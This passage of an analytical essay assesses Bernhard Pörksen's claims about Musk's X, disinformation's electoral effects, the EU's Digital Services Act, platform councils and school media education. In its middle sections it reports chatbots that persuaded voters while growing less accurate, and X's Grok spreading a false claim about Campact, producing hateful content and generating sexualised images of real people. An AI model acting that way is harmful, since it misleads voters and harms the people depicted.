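The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had sued unsuccessfully over earlier research. According to Mother Jones' *Election Disinformation From Elon Musk Is Drawing Billions of Views on X*, the group counted 50 false or misleading posts about the election that Musk had published between 1 January and 31 July 2024. Together they had 1.2 billion views, an average of 24 million each. The Star's *Study* (2024) gives typical claims, such as that Democrats were "importing voters" through illegal migration, and adds that none of the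 posts carried a Community Note. By November the group's count had risen to 2 billion views, for 87 posts according to the American broadcaster KEYT, or about 23 million each. DW reported a similar figure, over 21 million views, for a January 2025 repost in which Musk shared an invented quotation. In it, the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton appeared to admit that the EU had annulled Romania's election. Pörksen's version is therefore too high by a factor of about fifty.

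Even the correct total doesn't show how many people saw the posts, because X counts a view when a logged-in user's screen displays a post and can count the same person again. Forty million people who each saw these posts 30 times would produce 1.2 billion views, as would 200 million people who each saw them six times. The count includes people who scrolled past, read a post to mock it, already believed it, or live in other countries and cannot vote. Bots also make up some of the apparent audience. GZERO's *Musk promised to rid X of bots, but they love his tweets* reports that about 20 per cent of the accounts interacting with five of his election posts were bots. That figure covers replies and other interactions, so it doesn't show what share of the views came from bots.

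To measure persuasion, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not see the posts. CCDH instead valued the 17.1 billion views of all Musk's political posts after his July endorsement at roughly 24 million dollars in campaign advertising. KEYT reports that he had also given more than 118 million dollars to a group campaigning for Trump. By CCDH's estimate, his posts were worth about a fifth of those donations, which he could have made without owning X.

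The mistake matters because the single tweet was meant to show how much one person can do with one message. But the true figure arguably supports Pörksen's argument better. Fifty posts over seven months, many repeating the same few claims, are closer than one spectacular lie to how researchers think disinformation might work.

### Can anyone manipulate the public now?

On the same podcast, Pörksen appeared with Lars Gräßer of the Grimme Institute, which works on media education. Pörksen spoke of a "Demokratisierung medialer Manipulation" (democratisation of media manipulation), in which anyone can now spread the most absurd stories through digital media. He also named Iran, China, North Korea and Russia as autocratic states that push into Western networks with troll armies and deepfakes (images, video or sound that AI has made or altered to seem genuine). The podcast presented generative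 AI as people's second great encounter with AI, which had first sorted their feeds and now let them make things themselves.

It is odd to group troll armies with lone users as examples of democratisation, since a state with paid staff is not an ordinary user. Falsehoods have become easy for everyone to produce, but wide reach is still rare. The ZEW study also found that 0.08 per cent of the accounts in its sample were responsible for 30 per cent of the moderate to severe disinformation that others passed on. These accounts worked in tightly connected clusters.

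Edda Humprecht, who researches disinformation at the University of Jena, made much the same point two days before the German election of February 2025. In Science Media Center's *Soziale Medien, Recht und die Wahl in Deutschland* (2025), she said that false stories spread widely only when someone with a very large following picks them up, often a politician and sometimes a media outlet that does so by accident. She confirmed that Russian campaigns had targeted the Greens and their candidate Robert Habeck. She was less alarmed about AI than Pörksen, saying that the fakes that went viral were mostly of poor quality and tended to reinforce what people already believed.

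Image and video generators have improved much since she spoke, but later experiments suggest that text may be the greater worry. In late 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues published tests in which voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. In the American test, a bot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale. The effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were around ten points. A British-led study of nearly 77,000 people found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants had agreed to discuss politics, unlike people scrolling through a feed. Still, chatbots make it possible to hold a patient conversation with each voter, which no troll army had the resources to do before.

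X has such a chatbot built in. Its record is uneven:

- Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* found what its title says, and that the answers relied heavily on journalism.
- A Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop spreading a false claim by Grok about the campaign group Campact, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*.
- Testers at the German youth-protection body jugendschutz.net found considerable problems with hateful and extremist output in early 2026, as they describe in *Report Grok Hass und Extremismus Content durch KI*. The European Commission had by then opened proceedings against X over sexualised deepfakes.

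Users also bring Grok into arguments to settle them or to attack opponents. *‘Grok, is this true?’* (2026) examined 525 replies to Portuguese parties and politicians in which users called on Grok before the May 2025 election. Most were negative in tone. Grok gives ordinary users new means of manipulation, as Pörksen's phrase suggests. But in the Campact case the false statement came from the platform owner's product, which is the reverse of democratisation.

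### How much do voters change their minds?

Many researchers dispute the broader claim that platforms and disinformation explain the state of democracy. According to the introduction to the Science Media Center briefing, they cannot alone be the reason for polarisation or populists' election victories. Julia Metag, a communication scholar at Münster, said at the briefing that social media usually have only a very small influence on how people vote. Background, education and personal experience also matter, as does the weather on election day sometimes. Most party posts reach people who already support the party.

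In RPTU's *Politik und Social Media* (2025), the political communication researcher Christian von Sikorski lists other things that damage trust in politics, including corruption, scandals, inequality and poor handling of crises such as the pandemic. Discussing the pandemic with the bpb, Pörksen stressed the role of "disinformation professionals" who had systematically fed distrust, and spoke of a "new power of disinformation". He also mentioned a real conflict between people who put freedom first and people who put safety first, which would have divided families even without these professionals.

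Schwarzenegger adds that belief in the platforms' omnipotence is good advertising for them, since a company believed to steer elections also seems able to sell products. Humprecht warns that constant talk of disinformation can itself unsettle people. In a 2024 survey, 42 per cent of Germans worried about telling true from false online. Pörksen may add to that worry when he tells audiences that one false tweet drew 1.2 billion views.

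None of this affects the charge about the engineers, which concerns Musk's conduct and doesn't depend on whether voters noticed. The experiments directly tested the claim that X rewards outrage, and they support it. The claim about a "new power of disinformation" is plausible only in a weaker form. Disinformation could shift what people talk about, as Leibniz-HBI argued about Musk's support for the AfD, but nobody has shown that it decides elections. Effects of a few points are far too small to support Pörksen's description of a helpless society in his interview with the Stuttgarter Zeitung.

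Small effects can still be harmful. In that German election, the new left-wing party BSW missed the five per cent threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 10,000 votes. Metag and Humprecht both think that the effects of repeated exposure could add up over years, slowly distorting the climate of opinion and eroding trust in institutions. A seven-week experiment would miss most of that. Researchers would have to follow the same people for much longer and know what appeared in their feeds, but Humprecht says they still lack good access to the platforms' data.

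## What he asks of the EU, the companies and the schools

In the ZDF interview of November 2024, Pörksen said that the EU must stick to its standards and must not knuckle under ("kuschen") to Musk or let threats intimidate it. He also wanted the political centre to put far more effort into public debate, and the state to invest in media education much faster. He thought the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, went in the right direction, but he said so in half a sentence and did not discuss its provisions, which leaves open which of his complaints they address.

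### What the DSA requires

The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, which supervises these platforms, put X in this group in April 2023.

| Pörksen's complaint | Duty under the DSA | What the duty leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms select posts by hidden rules | State the main criteria of the recommender algorithm in plain language | Exact weights and short-lived changes |
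| Software learns what stirs each user | Offer a feed that does not rest on profiling | Users have to choose it |
| Musk promotes himself and leaves hateful posts up | Assess systemic risks every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit | The company describes the risks first |
| Disinformation has a "new power" | Give researchers access to data | Data can measure the power but not reduce it |
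| No institution has the force to stop Musk | Pay fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover | A rich owner can pay |

In Verfassungsblog's *Elon Musk, the Systemic Risk* (2025), the lawyer Julian Uhlenbusch explains that a systemic risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The harm must arise from the design, functioning or use of the service, and it can affect public debate and elections as well as individual rights. Uhlenbusch sees Musk's ability to tilt the feed as one form of a risk that such services pose because of their position, whoever owns them.

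The feed without profiling gives users only limited protection. Profiling means using data about the individual, so engineers who multiply the scores of the owner's posts by the same number for every user are not profiling anyone. His posts could therefore come first in the alternative feed as well. Switching feeds also does not undo the algorithm's earlier influence on whom people follow.

Disclosure has limits too. Twitter published part of its ranking code in March 2023, and readers found a label in it for posts whose author was Musk. The engineers removed the label and said they had used it only for statistics, but outsiders could not check this explanation by reading the code.

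None of these duties restricts who may own a platform. Musk could meet all of them and still keep X, or sell it to someone worse. He may also use it to support a political party. According to Pulse Z, the Commission said his conversation with Weidel did not violate the DSA, because platform owners have the same right as anyone else to endorse a candidate.

German law on media concentration comes closer to the ownership question, but probably wouldn't help. Under a new treaty the German states are planning, the media regulator would examine a merger only if a company had more than four billion euros of turnover in Germany. In epd medien's *Medienwissenschaftler Andree* (2026), the media lawyer Georgios Gounalakis objects that even the large tech platforms stay far below that. Sonja Utz, who like Pörksen works in Tübingen, suggests a more direct rule in heise online's *How Meta, Google, X &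 Co. threaten journalism and democracy*. She would like to stop "a single person buying an established platform and destroying it", if lawmakers could write such a ban with foresight. Pörksen's principle seems to need an ownership rule like this, but his proposals don't include one.

### The Commission's cases against X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023. According to Uhlenbusch, it doubted that Community Notes protected elections well enough, and had the same doubt about X's policy of leaving offensive posts up but showing them to fewer people. In January 2025, a week after the conversation with Weidel, the Commission asked for internal documents about the recommender algorithm and recent changes to it.

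The European Commission fined X 120 million euros on 5 December 2025, in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes two of the breaches: the paid blue tick misled users and exposed them to impersonation fraud, and X's public archive of advertisements was opaque and unreliable. X had also failed to give researchers proper access to public data. The Commission based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). Musk publicly replied "Bullshit", as reported in Tech Digest's *EU fines X €120 million for violating Digital Services Act*.

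The decision bears on the crisis of truth that Pörksen describes, because the tick once meant that Twitter had checked who somebody was and now mainly means that they have paid. It did not concern his main complaints, the ranking of Musk's posts and the hateful material. The fine, about 137 million dollars, is also small for Musk. Pörksen thought Musk could afford to lose three to five million a day on X, and at that rate the fine equals four to seven weeks of losses.

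X did submit a plan to correct the breaches, which the Commission accepted in July 2026. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU welcomed the plan as an important step in the right direction. X has six months to carry it out, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X* (2026), so the result will not be clear before January 2027.

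X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X in the case. The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine* quotes the department's argument that the Commission was trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". X serves Europeans through a company in Dublin, so the dispute is presumably about how far up the chain of owners the Commission may go. Cook and Chan (2026) note in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that this was the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months, and that Musk attended a state dinner at Trump's invitation that evening. Although governments often defend their own companies abroad, this is wealth being turned into political protection, as Pörksen had warned.

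The cases closer to his complaint are moving slowly. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission extended its 2023 proceedings on recommender algorithms and opened a new investigation into Grok, which users had been asking to undress people in photographs (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexualised images of children at 23,000 or more. She found that X's three annual risk reports never mention Grok as a risk, and that one classes the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The investigation was still open when she wrote, on 3 December.

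This is a serious weakness in the law, because a company can leave a product out of its risk report and so avoid the duty to make it safer. Vergnolle asks what regulators can hope to achieve against disinformation if they fail where the illegality is clearest. Regulators can, however, intervene in the design of a feed. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports such an intervention in November. A comparable decision on X's ranking would test the DSA, as an answer to Pörksen, much better than the fine for the blue tick.

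### The charge of censorship

American critics see the DSA as a danger to the freedom Pörksen wants it to protect. Turley (2024), in *We are Monitoring*, calls it one of the greatest assaults on free speech in history. He cites Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, who wrote to Musk in August 2024 to remind him of his duties under the law just before Musk interviewed Trump on X. Reason's *European and American Censors Want War With Elon Musk* describes Breton as the Commission's "would-be censor in chief". In December 2025 the US government announced visa bans on Breton and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation, two of them German.

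Breton's letter was a bad mistake. An official with power to punish a company should not warn its owner about an interview with a presidential candidate before it takes place. The Commission said at the time that Breton had not cleared the letter with its president, and he resigned the following month.

But the letter is not part of the DSA, which leaves it to other EU and national laws to define illegal speech. The DSA also obliges platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and to hear appeals, so it protects users against the kind of arbitrary exclusion that Musk's defenders remember from the old Twitter. According to RTÉ, 53 of the DSA's 93 articles deal with procedural safeguards against overreach by the Commission. The fine punished X for misleading and opaque practices, and X would have had to pay it whatever opinions its users held.

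A harder objection concerns systemic risk. The phrase "negative effects on civic discourse" is vague enough to cover lawful posts, and a company that fears a large fine may remove more than it has to. The Commission is also a political body. Uhlenbusch, who supports the law, admits that the Commission lacks proper democratic legitimacy for such decisions, and he wants parliaments, researchers and civil society to take part. Pörksen's principle that power in one sphere should not spill over into another implies that politicians should not supervise public debate any more than Musk should, so a regulator independent of the Commission would suit his argument better.

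### Liability and monopolies

The Cologne media scholar Martin Andree thinks the DSA does far too little. He argues that by the time someone has reported an illegal post and the platform has checked and removed it, the post has already damaged public debate. He proposes that anyone who earns money from content should be liable for it, as a newspaper is. He also wants to separate the transmission of content from the content business, require platforms to adopt open standards and allow links to outside sites, and cap each platform's market share at 30 per cent.

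According to Pörksen's figures, German users spend 71.8 per cent of their online time on the hundred largest platforms. The news site spiegel.de reaches 49 per cent of the population, but its visitors spend only 18 minutes a month there.

At a debate with Andree in Frankfurt on 1 December 2026, Gounalakis replied that liability would kill the platforms' business model. Andree might not mind that, so the effect on users is probably the better objection. If a post earns the company one cent and a lost lawsuit costs it 1,000 euros, the company would save money by deleting up to 100,000 doubtful but lawful posts to avoid one lawsuit. Owners would filter more than they do now, and the public would have little say in how. Andree answers that he would only stop platforms from earning money on criminal posts, not from carrying them. But advertisements run between posts in a feed, and a company would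 probably rather drop a doubtful post than show it for nothing. In an interview with Erbrich (2024), the Green politician Tabea Rößner was open to banning income from criminal content but saw no need to treat platforms as media.

Liability would also not cover much of what Pörksen objects to on X, because neither boosting one's own posts nor endorsing the AfD is a crime.

It is also unclear whether a cap on market share would affect Musk. X has far less than 30 per cent of all social media use, though it may have more than that among services for short public messages. In October 2024 the Commission decided that X was not a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, because businesses did not depend on it enough to reach their customers. Pörksen is concerned with power over opinion, which a service can have without dominating a market.

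Of the measures in Andree's programme, open standards would best address the problem of X. He compares them to email, where people with different providers can write to one another. If posts travelled between X and Bluesky in the same way, a technology writer could leave X and still reach their followers there, so nobody would have to wait for others to leave first. Musk would still own X, but he would have much less power over its users.

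The German states are considering another limit on what platform owners can decide. Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026) reports on plans to make services such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube regularly show journalism of public value in personal feeds. Ranking would then take account of public importance, which Pörksen finds missing from it. But somebody would have to decide which journalism qualifies, and established publishers would have an interest in that decision.

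### The editorial society and the platform council

Pörksen's proposals rely mostly on persuasion. In the editorial society he describes in *Digital Fever*, people would check a claim before passing it on, listen to the other side, ask whether a story matters and avoid exaggerating it. In a 2023 essay for APuZ, a journal of the bpb, he called this a "concrete utopia" and asked for editorial responsibility from social networks, journalism based on dialogue, and a school subject called *Medienmündigkeit* (media maturity). The editorial rules are harder to follow than they look, as his own mistake about the single tweet shows.

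He uses "dialogue" to mean that journalists should explain how they choose and check stories, admit errors, and answer their public instead of lecturing it. Readers who know how a newsroom corrects itself have a reason to trust it that does not depend on its authority. But this requires people to read its work, and 18 minutes a month leaves little time for dialogue.

Pörksen wants a platform council, modelled on the press council, that would make platform companies answer in public for how they run debate. In Germany, publishers' and journalists' associations appoint the members of the Press Council, which judges complaints from anyone by a published code. Its harshest sanction is a reprimand that the newspaper is supposed to print. A platform council on this pattern would include companies and journalists and, if it is to speak for the public, researchers and users too. It could demand that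 a company publish its rules for ranking and deletion, and explain or reverse a decision. But it could not fine anyone or inspect software without the company's consent, so it would rely mainly on public embarrassment.

Public embarrassment has influenced platforms before. In *The (Lacking) Accountability of Social Media Platforms*, a University of Bremen interview about research on platform rules, a researcher says that particular controversies often led companies to develop their policies, for example when Facebook removed the famous Vietnam War photograph in 2016. Embarrassment is less likely to work on Musk. After buying Twitter, he dissolved its volunteer Trust and Safety Council in December 2022, shortly before a scheduled meeting.

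German and Austrian researchers published a more detailed design in HIIG's *Democracy on the internet* (2023). In a year-long project, 35 people from six continents studied existing councils for media, television and AI. They recommend councils that advise the companies and represent citizens, industry and politics. Pörksen seems to have in mind a body that criticises from outside, whereas theirs would help companies with difficult decisions, such as how to treat a politician like Trump or whether recommender algorithms must promote diversity. They see little sense in a council for every platform or country and prefer one overarching commission on human rights online, modelled on the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law.

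A single commission would be harder for one owner to ignore or dissolve, but it would still only advise. Choosing its members would also be delicate. The German government of the time wanted state representatives on platform councils, which raises the same worry about state influence as politicians' seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. A council would have more influence if the European Commission had to consider its findings when judging a company's risk report. A company that left out a product like Grok would then at least face an independent account of the omission, and the DSA would gain some of the outside voices that Uhlenbusch finds lacking.

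### Tablets without a plan

Pörksen is angriest about schools. He told ZDF that Germany was living through a media revolution comparable to the invention of writing or printing, yet seriously believed it could respond by dropping a few pallets of iPads over school buildings on a rainy afternoon. He also called the *Digitalpakt*, the federal programme that pays for school technology, "botched". On the Medientage podcast he objected that every school was developing its own concept of media education while autocratic states were arming themselves on a gigantic scale. In *Desinformation tötet* ("Disinformation kills"), an essay for Press Freedom Day in 2022, he had already complained that education policy was in a deep sleep. He was equally critical of media educators, who in his view use empty phrases about digital skills and avoid saying which standards they want to teach.

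The federal government and the states agreed on a second *Digitalpakt* in December 2024, worth five billion euros until 2030. Schools may spend the money on teacher training and new lesson plans as well as devices, so the jibe about iPads is less accurate now. His proposal for a separate subject is still disputed. Opponents say that schools cannot take on every social problem and that media already come up in all subjects. In practice, this means that how much pupils learn about media depends on their individual teachers.

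Media education can have some effect. In a 2020 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave people a short list of tips for spotting false news. Americans who saw it became 26.5 per cent better at telling false headlines from mainstream ones, but the tips made no difference among villagers in northern India. A school subject would also not reach older people. Guess and other colleagues had earlier found that Americans over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from false news sites in 2016 as the youngest adults did.

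Education can improve people's judgement of the posts they see, but the platform decides which posts those are. This is the more basic problem behind Johach's complaint about the weight Pörksen puts on individuals. Pupils who learn to trace a photograph to its source still cannot notice that a company has changed the weight its algorithm gives a reply. Politicians who offer media education instead of rules for companies do shift the burden to users, and the companies have good reason to welcome that. Pörksen, however, asks for both, as does the health and education researcher Klaus Hurrelmann in the Hertie School's *Banning social media would not solve the underlying problems*.

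Age limits require companies to do more of the work. Rhein-Zeitung's *Experten begrüßen geplante Social-Media-Beschränkungen* (2026) reports on EU plans for age checks, restricted "mini accounts" and time limits for young users. Such limits only partly fit Pörksen's aim of maturity, because young people barred from a platform cannot practise using it well, and the limits end just when people start to vote. A new school subject would also take time, since a twelve-year-old who began it in 2027 would first vote in a federal election in 2033. By comparison, Musk's engineers needed about a day to change the feed, if Platformer's account is right.
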